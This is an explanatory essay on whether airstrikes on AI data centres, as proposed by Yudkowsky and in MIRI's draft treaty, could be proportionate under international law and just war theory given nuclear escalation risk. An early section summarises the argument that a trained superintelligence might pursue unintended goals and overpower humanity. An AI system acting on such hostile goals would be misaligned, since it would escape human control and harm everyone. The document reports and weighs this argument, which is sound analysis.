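# Jus ad bellum proportionality when weighing nuclear-war risk against AI extinction risk

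## The 2023 call to accept some risk of nuclear war

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an article in TIME calling for a worldwide ban on training large AI systems. He wanted governments to enforce the ban by airstrike if necessary, and to accept some risk of nuclear war. International law and the older moral tradition of just war theory both require a state's resort to force to be proportionate, meaning that the harm it causes must not be excessive for what it achieves. Whether a strike made on Yudkowsky's reasoning could meet that requirement depends on how one weighs a chance of nuclear war against a chance of human extinction.

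Yudkowsky wrote the article in response to an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI systems), cap the computing power anyone may use in training, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange"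 if that is necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

The argument that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone starts with how modern AI systems are made. Instead of engineers writing a system's behaviour line by line, an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out the rest of the argument as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares later developed it. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, much as a chess engine behaves as though it wanted to win. Those goals need not be the ones the engineers intended, and a system that outthinks all of humanity would have little use for people and every advantage in a fight with them. Nobody could learn from the mistake,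 because the first failure would leave no survivors. Kraus finds the case vivid but unproven, because it leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile system would win, and what people would do in the years before one exists. Yudkowsky expressed no such doubts in 2023, when he called extinction the obvious result.

### Ranking outcomes and trading risks

The passage on nuclear exchange contains two claims. The first is that extinction through AI is worse than a full nuclear exchange, so preventing it comes first. The second is that states should accept some added chance of nuclear war to lower the chance of dangerous training runs. The second claim does not follow from the first, though it is easy to assume that it does.

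Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people and that AI extinction would kill all 8 billion now alive. Anyone who counts deaths will rank extinction as worse. Now suppose that an airstrike on a data centre lowers the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point and raises the probability of nuclear war by 10 points. The strike prevents 80 million expected deaths (1 per cent of 8 billion) and causes 200 million (10 per cent of 2 billion), so someone who goes by expected deaths should refuse it, even if they fully accept the ranking. If the two probability changes are swapped, the strike prevents 800 million expected deaths and causes 20 million, and the same person, with the same ranking, should accept it. Someone who thought the two catastrophes equally bad would accept it too, so ranking extinction as worse is not necessary to justify the strike.

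Yudkowsky's words "some risk" suggest that by "priority" he meant something less than absolute priority. If the priority were absolute, the ranking would settle the matter, because any reduction in extinction risk, however small, would outweigh any increase in the risk of nuclear war. It would then permit a near-certain nuclear war to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

Yudkowsky described the benefit as a lower risk of large training runs rather than a lower risk of extinction. For him the two are nearly the same. Someone who expects most large runs to be harmless would see much less benefit in stopping one, so correspondingly less nuclear risk would be worth accepting to stop it.

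### The clarification of 31 March

The call drew criticism from the blogger titotal and others, and some journalists misread it. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear attack on countries that would not stop their research. VICE had added the nuclear threat, though its headline was a blunt but recognisable version of his ranking.

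Two days after publication, Yudkowsky responded to readings of this kind. He said he had proposed a conventional strike, not a nuclear first strike, and still supported the taboo against nuclear first strikes. The nuclear risk was that the other country might respond with nuclear weapons. He said the strike should go ahead even if the country building the data centre is a nuclear power and threatens nuclear retaliation.

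This settles who would use nuclear weapons first, but it does much less to reduce the escalation risk, the added probability that a use of force leads to nuclear use. VICE held that an American airstrike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese airstrike on an American one, would certainly start a war. Its evidence, mostly the tension between the two countries at the time, doesn't justify that certainty, but the worry still applies despite the misreading. Destroying a city does the same harm when it is done in retaliation, though moral theories differ on how much of that harm to attribute to the state that struck first.

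Yudkowsky gave an example in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs carry "some risk" of annihilating humanity. He said they would not let Russia build a large GPU cluster, even if they knew for certain that Russia would respond to its destruction with nuclear weapons. On the invented figures above, a certain nuclear war is worth accepting only if the strike lowers the chance of extinction by more than 25 percentage points, because 2 billion is a quarter of 8 billion. Yudkowsky's own estimate of the danger was far higher than that, but the allies in his example believe only that there is "some risk", which is not enough to justify destroying the cluster.

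Much of the rest of the clarification concerns deterrence. He argued that states should announce well in advance what would make them use force, so that nobody builds a cluster believing the threat is a bluff. He thought this held even if the allies were wrong about the danger, since Russia would still need to know how they would act. If the warning works, nobody launches a strike and there is no escalation risk from one. Proportionality becomes pressing when the warning has failed and the target is a government that has heard the threat and decided to defy it.

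Yudkowsky conceded that treaties ordinarily bind only their signatories and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited as precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The strike shows a state destroying a facility before it becomes dangerous, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is little help in weighing the risk of nuclear war against the risk of AI extinction. In a note written the day before the clarification, he also wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been open about this partly so that critics could argue, as a proportionality objection does, that his treaty was "not worth its cost in force".

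### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is MIRI's president, kept the position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". This reason again ranks the two dangers by how many people each could kill and leaves out how likely either is to do so. The omission matters little for Yudkowsky and Soares, since they regard extinction as close to certain once anyone builds a superintelligence. A reader who puts the chance at 5 or 10 per cent still needs an argument that takes likelihood into account.

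*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, does the same thing. It says that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalates, "saving the human race ought to qualify". That may be right, but it is a judgement about the worth of the cause. The piece doesn't consider how likely a given strike would be to save the human race or to set off the war.

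They expect force to be rare. They argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build the technology, and that a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test a coalition of great powers. In their account, the government most likely to defy the ban is one that does not believe in the danger. Such a government would see a strike as an attack on a valuable part of its industry and would have the usual reasons to retaliate. Their confidence in deterrence is therefore weakest for the states against which the coalition would have to use force.

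Reviewers disagreed about this part of the book. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* gave the plan a "huge chance" of starting a thermonuclear war and mocked the idea that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. Transformer's *Book Review* found the demands understandable given what the authors believe, and observed that an implicit threat of force backs every international agreement. That observation does not address the hard case of an open threat against a nuclear-armed state that never joined the agreement.

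### Necessity, proportionality and the conduct of war

*Jus ad bellum* is the body of legal or moral rules on when a state may resort to force. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it, and customary law adds that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Just war theorists usually give a longer list of conditions: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, last resort and proportionality.

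Necessity, to which last resort is a close relative, is about alternatives. Could sanctions or an inspection have stopped the data centre with less harm? Proportionality is about the price. An airstrike may be the only way to stop a training run and still do more harm than stopping the run is worth. (Lawyers disagree on whether the legal rule includes that weighing or only forbids more force than the defence needs.)

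*Jus in bello*, the law on how a state fights, has its own proportionality rule, and the shared name causes confusion. The *jus in bello* rule applies to each attack separately and forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A missile strike that destroys a remote data centre at night and kills nobody would easily pass this test, judged on the harm at the site. But if the strike also carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation, the decision to launch it could still be disproportionate under *jus ad bellum*, which covers the resort to force as a whole and the war that may follow.

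### Article XII of the draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team put the enforcement proposal into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out terms for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs), monitor runs above 10²², and move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into supervised facilities. Abecassis compares the arrangement to the defensive military coalitions that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat.

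Article XII, "Protective Actions", allows a member to act on credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the restrictions or is about to do so. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The member must first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". It must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or change a regime, and it must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

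The drafters mention escalation once, giving the "harms and escalatory nature" of Protective Actions as the reason for treating them as a last resort. This is a rule of necessity, which requires a state to try other things first. When those have failed, or when time is short, nothing in Article XII requires the state to consider whether the escalation risk is low enough to go ahead. The article therefore treats a strike with a 1 per cent chance of bringing nuclear retaliation the same as one with a 90 per cent chance.

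Article XII also uses the word "proportionate" without defining it. Members may take actions that are "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities", and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action for necessity, proportionality and proper targeting. That wording compares the force with what is needed to stop the AI project, so a strike just large enough to wreck the data centre looks proportionate whatever its consequences. The Council could read the word more broadly and weigh the harms on both sides, but the treaty gives it no method for doing so. It would also review the strike only afterwards, perhaps after retaliation. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by unanimous consensus, so a finding against an American strike would seem to need American consent. The nearly identical text on the book's website,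 If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, adds only that the Council reports to a conference of all the parties.

Treaty members promise not to regard a measured Protective Action as a provocation or take reprisals for it, which might reduce the risk of escalation. That promise could help a good deal between the United States and China if they kept it. But it would not bind a nuclear power outside the treaty, which is the case Yudkowsky's clarification was about.

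The benefit side of the argument is equally undeveloped. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough for governments to act. That is a strong argument for negotiating a treaty but an incomplete one for bombing a particular data centre, because the strike removes only as much of the 10 per cent as that data centre contributes. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that they deliberately set the limits low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the level at which the ban begins.

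MIRI's partial answer is that states that grasp the danger may attack one another's AI projects with or without a treaty, and the draft is meant to give them other options, such as verification and a procedure for disputes. If that is right, the treaty could lower the overall risk of war even though it authorises strikes, which is a good reason to sign it. But a government about to launch a strike would still have to judge what that strike risks and what it prevents, and Article XII does not help it do so. The article may not be meant to provide that help. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents the text as a starting point by people who are not policy experts.

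Article XII opens by citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence, and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one in any ordinary sense. Destroying the data centre would look more like preventive force, which is used against a danger that is not yet an actual or imminent attack, and the legal basis for that is very doubtful. If the state has no right to use force, the strike is unlawful however much good it does, and its proportionality does not need to be assessed. Even assuming that a state has some right to use force against a data centre that may threaten everyone, it must still show that the harm it risks is not excessive relative to the harm it hopes to prevent.

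## What the law of self-defence weighs

Article 51 of the UN Charter does not mention proportionality. The requirement comes from customary international law, the rules states follow because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated it in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations and supported the Contra rebels. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting arms from Nicaragua. The Court rejected the argument, chiefly because Nicaragua had not committed an armed attack. It also held that self-defence permits only measures that are necessary and proportionate to the attack, and that the mining and the oil attacks could not have been proportionate to the aid El Salvador's rebels had received.

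Few lawyers now dispute that self-defence must be proportionate, but they disagree about what must be proportionate to what. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice compared American force with Nicaragua's aid to Salvadoran rebels without explaining why that was the right comparison, and its later rulings have not settled the question. *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond* (Kreß 2026), a study of Israel's use of force in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023, finds that the Court has shown some inclination to weigh harms against each other but has never set out a considered position.

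Kretzmer (2013), in *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum*, traces much of the confusion to two competing tests. The "tit for tat" test compares the defensive force with the attack, so the sinking of one patrol boat would not justify sinking a fleet. The "means-end" test, also called the functional test, compares the force with its purpose, so sinking the fleet would be proportionate if nothing less would stop the attacks. Kretzmer thinks the means-end test is usually the right one, because a state's only justification for using force on its own authority is to defend itself, but he would keep tit for tat for cases such as a limited attack. He adds that lawyers have neglected whether the harm done by the force outweighs the benefit to the state using it, because they assume that this question belongs only to *jus in bello*. He calls this "narrow proportionality",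 which is close to what other lawyers call the quantitative test.

The tit-for-tat test limits a response by the scale of the attack. It does not help with a data centre, because a training run that has not yet produced a dangerous system has killed nobody and there is no attack to measure. That leaves the functional and quantitative tests.

### Force measured against its aim

The functional test owes much of its influence to Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who reported on state responsibility to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. In his 1980 report, which Kreß quotes, Ago wrote that proportionality concerns the relationship between defensive action and its purpose, which is to halt and repel the attack or, if the law allows preventive self-defence at all, to keep it from happening. He saw necessity and proportionality as "two sides of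 the same coin", and thought it a mistake to require the defence to match the attack in scale, since a state may need far more force to stop an attack than the attacker used to begin it.

In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1620th meeting* (1980), near the end of his presentation, Ago contrasted self-defence with reprisals, which answer one injury with another and so ought to match it. He argued that the law could not limit a state under attack in any way that might jeopardise the success of its response. He conceded only that the response must be reasonable, because self-defence could not justify "a genuine act of aggression" in reply to a minor attack. Willem Riphagen, the Dutch member, went further and said that the question of proportionality did not arise in self-defence against an armed attack. He pointed out that aggressors often suffer more than they meant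 to inflict. The American member, Stephen Schwebel, agreed with Ago on proportionality but thought the Commission should not try to settle whether preventive self-defence was lawful.

The test still has firm defenders. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* describes collateral damage as a matter for the law on the conduct of war, with no direct bearing on *jus ad bellum* proportionality. In *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum*, Gill adds what he calls a quantitative element, which is that the defence should be roughly commensurate with the scale of the attack. But he too rejects matching the harm inflicted against the harm the attack would do.

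A test that measures force against its aim depends heavily on how broadly one defines the aim. On the narrow view, a state may only halt and repel the attack under way. On the wider view, it may also prevent further attacks that it reasonably expects. According to Kreß, Kretzmer would let a state reduce reasonably foreseeable future threats, unless the attack it suffered was limited, localised and unconnected to a larger pattern. The German lawyer Georg Nolte criticised that as too permissive, but accepted that "repelling" an attack needs a somewhat flexible reading. Kretzmer remarks that arguments about proportionality are usually arguments about aims, and a strike on a data centre would produce such an argument. The coalition might want to stop one training run, destroy the country's AI chips, or ensure that nobody there ever builds a superintelligence. Each aim would justify more force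 than the one before. However, lawyers have developed their views about legitimate aims mostly for cases where the enemy has already attacked.

### Harm weighed against harm

The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) takes the opposing view. The association is a private body of international lawyers, and its committee worked on the subject for eight years. In the committee's scheme, necessity covers both whether a state needs to use force and how much it needs, while proportionality is a separate balancing requirement. Like Ago, the committee rejects a pure "equivalence of scale" between attack and defence, and it cites him on the legitimate aims of self-defence. But it then asks whether achieving those aims outweighs the harm the force causes, which is the kind of limit he thought a state under attack should not have to accept. Under this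 test, a state could use the least force capable of stopping an attack and still break the law.

Kreß sat on that committee but is more guarded about what the law now requires. He treats the functional test as a minimum that applies in every case, and as part of necessity. He is uncertain whether states must also pass the quantitative test. The ordinary rules for interpreting treaties do not help. When representatives of 35 states negotiated a definition of aggression at the UN, their discussions clearly supported a purely functional reading. More recent government statements give some support to the quantitative test. In October 2023 Norway's prime minister said that Israel's operation had gone "beyond proportionality" and pointed to the consequences for civilians in Gaza. The following January, Ireland told the Security Council that the death toll, the destruction of homes and the displacement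 of as many as 2 million people showed that Israel was exceeding the limits of self-defence. Kreß leaves open whether such statements are consistent enough to establish a rule.

He suggests two reasons why governments avoid a clear commitment. First, they disagree about which kinds of damage count, and they can seldom predict the damage accurately. Second, they do not want a rule that might oblige them to stop fighting before they have finished defending themselves. Both reasons would be stronger for a government that believed it was preventing human extinction. It would have to predict two catastrophes that have never happened, and if force was judged disproportionate, it would have to leave in place a danger to everyone, including its own population.

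Those who accept a quantitative test disagree about how far the harm may exceed the benefit. Under the committee's wording, force is disproportionate unless achieving its aims outweighs its harmful effects. A more cautious group of scholars would call force excessive only if its harm greatly outweighs the harm expected from letting the attack continue. Kreß sees a strong argument for a test of this kind, because civilians seldom bear moral responsibility for their government's decision to attack, but he does not decide whether the law already includes one.

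Kreß does commit himself in one situation, where an armed group attacks from the territory of a state or people unable to stop it. He argues that the damage done by the defence must not "substantially outweigh" the damage the attack has done and would go on to do. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin calls this "soft proportionality". One of Kreß's sources for a quantitative limit is much stricter. In 1836, after a border incident, Mexico's envoy wrote to the United States that a state may injure a third party in defending itself only if, among other things, the injury it fears is "infinitely greater" than the one it is about to cause. Kreß considers that too demanding when the danger comes from the territory of the state that suffers the intrusion.

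The choice of threshold can decide a case. Suppose a strike would kill 120 people and prevent the deaths of 100. It fails under the committee's wording but passes under the soft version, since 120 is not substantially more than 100. If it would prevent 200 deaths, it also passes under the committee's wording, but still fails under the Mexican envoy's.

It is unclear which of these standards would govern a strike on a data centre. Kreß's reasoning about armed groups might extend to a company training a dangerous system in a country too weak to stop it, although a company training a model is not attacking anyone. In the case Yudkowsky described, however, the government itself builds or protects the cluster, so most of Kreß's special reasons for a quantitative test do not apply. The general argument about innocent civilians would still apply strongly, because few of the people at risk in the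 target country would have had any say in the project.

### Whose harm counts

The main harm weighed against the defender's use of force is harm to civilians in the state it attacks. In his assessment of Gaza, Kreß treats civilian deaths, injuries, displacement and destroyed property as the core of the damage, giving particular weight to deaths and to physical and mental harm. On Israel's side he counts every type of damage, and he would include the widespread sense of vulnerability that Hamas's attack created. He also counts the threat from Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, who attacked Israel in support of Hamas. He considers it enough that their attacks followed as a "proximate consequence" of Hamas's, even if the three groups were not acting under one command.

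Nuclear retaliation for a strike on a data centre would fall largely on the striking states' own people. Kreß's method of accounting, which he designed for a different problem, would count their deaths alongside the deaths from AI, as harm that helps to justify the strike. He counts the losses Israel suffers during the fighting on Israel's side of the balance, as long as the force it was using could count as lawful self-defence. That makes sense for a state already under attack, since the more harm the attacker does, the more force the victim may use to stop it. Applied to the data centre, the method has the strange result that a more devastating retaliation would make the original strike easier to defend. Requiring the force to be lawful does not prevent this, because the weighing has to establish whether the strike is lawful.

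A government deciding whether to launch should count its own citizens' likely deaths against launching. This fits more easily with Kretzmer's formulation, because he compares the harm done by the force with the benefit to the state using it, and a state that loses several cities has gained much less from destroying a data centre.

There is a strong case for counting harm to third states, though lawyers have usually protected them in a different way. Riphagen told the Commission in 1980 that a state defending itself must in principle still respect the neutrality of third states, and he objected that Ago's draft article could seem to excuse a defender's acts towards everyone. A conventional strike would rarely affect a neutral country, but a nuclear exchange could spread fallout across borders and, if the smoke cooled the climate, ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the conflict.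 Mexico's standard of 1836, which Kreß found too strict for the state where the danger originates, was about injury to this kind of third party. If lawyers applied it to these countries, the strike would have to prevent something incomparably worse than what it risked. Human extinction might qualify, if the strike were likely enough to prevent it.

The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, is the best authority on harm to the environment and future generations. The Court held that states must consider the environment when they assess what is necessary and proportionate in pursuing legitimate military objectives. It also took account of the power of nuclear weapons to harm future generations when it applied the law on the use of force. Both points make it harder to ignore the lasting effects of a nuclear war. However, the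 Court was considering a state's own use of nuclear weapons, whereas the coalition would be using conventional weapons and risking nuclear use by others.

The Court was concerned with later generations who would live in a damaged world, so its reasoning does not extend well to extinction, which would prevent those generations from existing. The opinion does not require a state to count people who would never be born, even if some moral theories give them great weight. A lawyer's argument would be safer if it counted only people now alive, which would still mean 8 billion deaths if the threat is real.

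### One strike under two tests

Suppose a coalition fires cruise missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed state. The missiles kill thirty guards and technicians and destroy the chips. The state's government had warned that it might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

Under the functional test, a lawyer would ask whether the missiles did more than was needed to stop the project. The strike was proportionate if only missiles would have worked, regardless of the nuclear warning, but excessive if the coalition could have stopped the project with a cyberattack or by cutting the power supply. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty follows almost the same formula.

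Ago introduced his requirement of reasonableness to rule out a massive response to a small attack, and he did not apply it to what the enemy might do next. It is therefore a weak basis for taking the warning into account. A supporter of the test could better argue that the real aim is the safety of the coalition's people, so a strike that gets their cities destroyed has failed. That is a sensible way to think about defence, but it defines the aim more broadly than Ago did. For him, the aim was simply to halt or prevent the attack.

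The functional test can permit more escalation when a project is hard to stop. A government whose data centre has been destroyed may still have its engineers, copies of its models and a supply of new chips. Kreß argues that a state need not forgo force if doing so would leave more than a negligible risk that the attack on it will continue. A coalition that applied the same idea to AI could bomb the remaining data centres, then the chip factories and the power stations. Each strike might be no more than the aim required, but each would give the target state more reason to use its nuclear weapons.

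The quantitative test covers the danger of retaliation if retaliation counts as harm the strike would cause. Kreß counts the attacks by Hezbollah and the Houthis as consequences of Hamas's attack, even though both groups made their own decisions. Retaliation that a government had announced in advance would follow at least as directly from the strike, though the coalition might object that a nuclear launch would be that government's own decision and crime.

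Lawyers must also decide how to count a harm that may never happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strike carries a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people. A lawyer who counts only certain harm will count thirty deaths. One who counts the worst case in full will count 2 billion, and one who multiplies the deaths by their probability will count 40 million. Under the committee's report, states should weigh the harmful effects of force against its aims, but the report does not specify which of these methods to use. In 1996 the Court found it unnecessary to quantify the risk of nuclear escalation.

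Kreß had to estimate the harm Hamas would have done if Israel had not fought back. He used Hamas's earlier attacks as a rough guide, cautiously citing a count of 27 Israeli civilians killed in four short wars between 2008 and 2021, and assumed that Israel would have been better prepared the next time. No comparable record exists for nuclear exchanges between two nuclear-armed states or for extinction caused by AI.

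Some critics had argued that Israel's use of force was unnecessary because it would drive young Palestinians to join Hamas and so lead to more violence later. Kreß replies that this prediction is too speculative for the law to take into account, and that it concerns the wider future, when the question was Israel's immediate safety. He was discussing necessity, but a coalition might use the same reasoning to exclude nuclear retaliation from the proportionality assessment. That would be unwise, because the reasoning applies more strongly to the extinction risk that is the coalition's reason for striking. A government has openly threatened the retaliation, which could come within hours. Extinction requires that the project succeed in building a superintelligence, that the system turn out hostile, and that nobody manage to stop it, perhaps years from now.

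## What just war theory counts on each side

Lawyers disagree about whether a state defending itself must weigh the harm it does. Most just war theorists accept that it must, but they disagree about which goods and harms count. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) shaped much of that debate. Hurka counts only the goods that belong to the war's just causes, such as defeating an aggressor or stopping a genocide. He rejects adding up everything good and bad that a war would bring about, because that would count too many goods. The Second World War ended the Depression, for example, but a state may not kill people to end a recession, and an economic boom cannot make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate.

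Some aims cannot justify starting a war but count once something else has justified it. Hurka's main example is disarming a state that might attack in future. If disarmament has only this secondary status, he writes, Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor was wrong, but disarming Iraq became a legitimate aim after it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Yudkowsky cited Osirak as a precedent for bombing data centres, and a data centre that may one day produce a dangerous system is likewise a future threat. On Hurka's account, the benefit of destroying it counts only if the danger of extinction is by itself a sufficient cause for force.

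If reducing extinction risk from AI is a just cause for war, a coalition could count that reduction as a benefit, but not its own continued lead in AI or the jobs its workers would keep because a rival's systems never reached the market.

Hurka puts no similar limit on harms. Economic damage and damage to scientific research both count against a war, even though economic gain does not count for it. If the data centre would have helped to find a cancer drug, the loss of the drug counts against the strike, as do the deaths of the people the missiles kill. A low chance of success also makes a war disproportionate, because it reduces the expected good but not the destruction. In a later essay, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka describes the final step as subtracting the harms from the benefits and asking whether the result is "sufficiently positive". He has no formula for how positive that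 is. When the goods and harms are as different as self-government and death, he thinks we have to rely on intuition, which gives clear answers only in fairly extreme cases.

### People who are liable to harm and people who are not

Jeff McMahan, the leading critic of traditional just war theory, sorts harms by who suffers them. In *Proportionate Defense*, he says that a person is liable to a harm when he has forfeited his right against it, usually by being responsible for a threat to someone else. A person is liable only to a limited amount of harm. If killing a man is the only way to stop him from giving you a vicious pinch, you must put up with the pinch, because he has not forfeited his right to life. Force that exceeds the limit is disproportionate in what McMahan calls the narrow sense.

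Wide proportionality covers harm to people who are not liable to it, such as bystanders. A state may override their rights only to prevent a substantially greater harm to other innocent people. McMahan calls this a lesser-evil justification and holds that force disproportionate in the wide sense is always wrong. Force that is disproportionate only in the narrow sense may still be permissible if the excess harm is itself the lesser evil.

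In the strike imagined earlier, missiles kill thirty guards and technicians. Some of them might be liable to be killed. McMahan thinks that a driver distracted by her phone is liable to defensive killing if that is the only way to save the pedestrian in front of her, even though she does not deserve to die, so a technician with good intentions could still be liable. A guard at the gate contributes much less to the danger, and McMahan believes that even some soldiers in unjust wars bear too little responsibility to be liable to death.

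A large staff makes the question harder, because each person contributes so little. McMahan imagines a thousand malicious people, each about to press a button that will cause the same victim a barely perceptible pain. The combined pain will amount to torture. He tentatively concludes that none of the thousand is liable to be killed, since killing any one of them would spare the victim almost nothing, though he reports that several eminent philosophers disagree. An AI project differs because the total harm is so large. If 5,000 employees shared equally in a real threat to 8 billion people, each one's share would be 1.6 million lives.

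The nuclear risk falls almost entirely under wide proportionality. McMahan allows that many civilians bear slight responsibility for an unjust war their state is fighting, perhaps enough to make them liable to the effects of economic sanctions. That is far from enough to make them liable to be killed in a nuclear war. Children, people in neutral countries and most of the coalition's own citizens bear no responsibility at all. The strike on the data centre therefore needs a lesser-evil justification even if every employee there is liable.

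It might need one for the employees too. McMahan thinks that a war has a just cause only if the people it must attack are liable to attack. If the engineers reasonably believed that their work was safe, they may not be liable. Some theorists hold that a war without a just cause can still be permissible when it prevents a much greater evil. Such a war would be unjust, because it would infringe the rights of the people attacked, but it would be morally justified. That may be the most accurate description of what Yudkowsky proposed.

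### Retaliation chosen by someone else

If the bombed state retaliates with nuclear weapons, its leaders will have chosen to do so. A supporter of the strike can therefore argue that the deaths are mainly their responsibility and should count for less, or for nothing, against the coalition. Ordinary self-defence gives this argument some support. Hurka imagines a victim who fights off an attacker, knowing that the frustrated attacker will go on to hurt weaker people. The later assaults are regrettable, but the victim still has the right to defend himself. Counting retaliation in full would also invite blackmail, because a government could protect any project, however dangerous, by threatening to burn cities. Paul Ramsey, a theologian who defended American tactics in Vietnam, argued similarly that an enemy should not gain immunity by placing his missile bases in the middle of his cities.

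Hurka argues against completely discounting harm chosen by a wrongdoer. When Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for fighting them, but most people believe that doing so would have been terribly wrong because it could have set off a global nuclear war. If harm chosen by a wrongdoer counted for nothing, NATO could justifiably have fought even if it had been certain that nuclear war would follow. The same reasoning would abolish proportionality altogether, since all the damage in a just war follows from the enemy's wrongful decision to resist.

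Hurka describes several partial discounts that avoid that result. The broadest reduces the weight of any harm that another agent chooses. A narrower one applies only when the people who make the choice are the ones who suffer, as suicide bombers do. Another applies only when the enemy's choice merely affects how much damage our own act does, as when a government fails to repair water plants that we bombed. Nuclear retaliation starts a new process of destruction, so under both narrower rules its harm would count in full, except for any deaths among those who ordered it. Hurka finds no decisive argument for any of these views and leaves the question open.

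McMahan imagines a country, Justitia, fighting a just war against Aggressia, which threatens to destroy the capital of Justitia's closest ally with a nuclear weapon unless Justitia stops. He asks whether that threat could make it wrong for Justitia to go on. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, McMahan (2024) regards Ukraine's defence as a model of a just war, but thinks direct NATO intervention would be disproportionate because of the risk of escalation. An unjust aggressor can make otherwise permissible force wrong by credibly threatening a serious enough harm in response.

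This means that nuclear blackmail sometimes makes it morally wrong, as well as dangerous, to resist. That is an ugly conclusion, but I think ignoring the threat would be worse, because most of the people harmed would not be those who made it.

Even a generous discount, one that halved the weight of retaliation, would only double the escalation risk that a state may accept. The discount also applies only to what the other side does. McMahan's judgement about NATO rests partly on the chance that its own members would reply with nuclear weapons, whatever they had intended beforehand. In a nuclear exchange, the coalition's own missiles would cause a large share of the deaths, and the coalition could not attribute those deaths to anyone else's choice.

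Consent might help the supporter's case more. When Noam Chomsky suggested that Ukraine should make concessions to avoid destruction, McMahan replied that Ukrainians have the right to decide whether to endure the risks of continued war. The citizens of the striking states could likewise accept some danger to themselves to lower the risk of extinction, but they could not accept it on behalf of countries outside the conflict. McMahan agrees with Chomsky that risks to the wider world could make even Ukraine's defence disproportionate.

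### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A coalition that bombs the data centre helps to cause any war that follows. If it holds back and the AI kills everyone, it has failed to prevent a catastrophe that others caused. Most people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and this difference could greatly raise the expected benefit needed to justify a strike.

McMahan judges it disproportionate to bomb a military target when doing so would save twenty innocent civilians but kill ten others as a side effect. To show how such a limit might work, he supposes that a state may kill five innocent people as a side effect of saving a hundred, but not six, though he admits that the precision is artificial. The strike discussed earlier carried a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill 2 billion people. If all deaths counted equally, it would have to lower extinction risk by more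 than half a percentage point to be proportionate, but under McMahan's illustrative ratio of twenty to one, it would have to lower that risk by 10 points.

Fabre, in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, applies the same distinction to decisions made under uncertainty. Writing soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, she asks when outside states may use force to deter threats to international peace. These states could mistakenly intervene when peace was not in danger and wrongfully cause grievous harm, or mistakenly stay out when it was and wrongfully allow such harm. She concludes that, other things being roughly equal, they should err on the side of not harming. She doubts that deterrent force against nuclear powers is justified in the world as it is, because the states most capable of causing a global crisis are also the hardest to deter and the most dangerous to fight.

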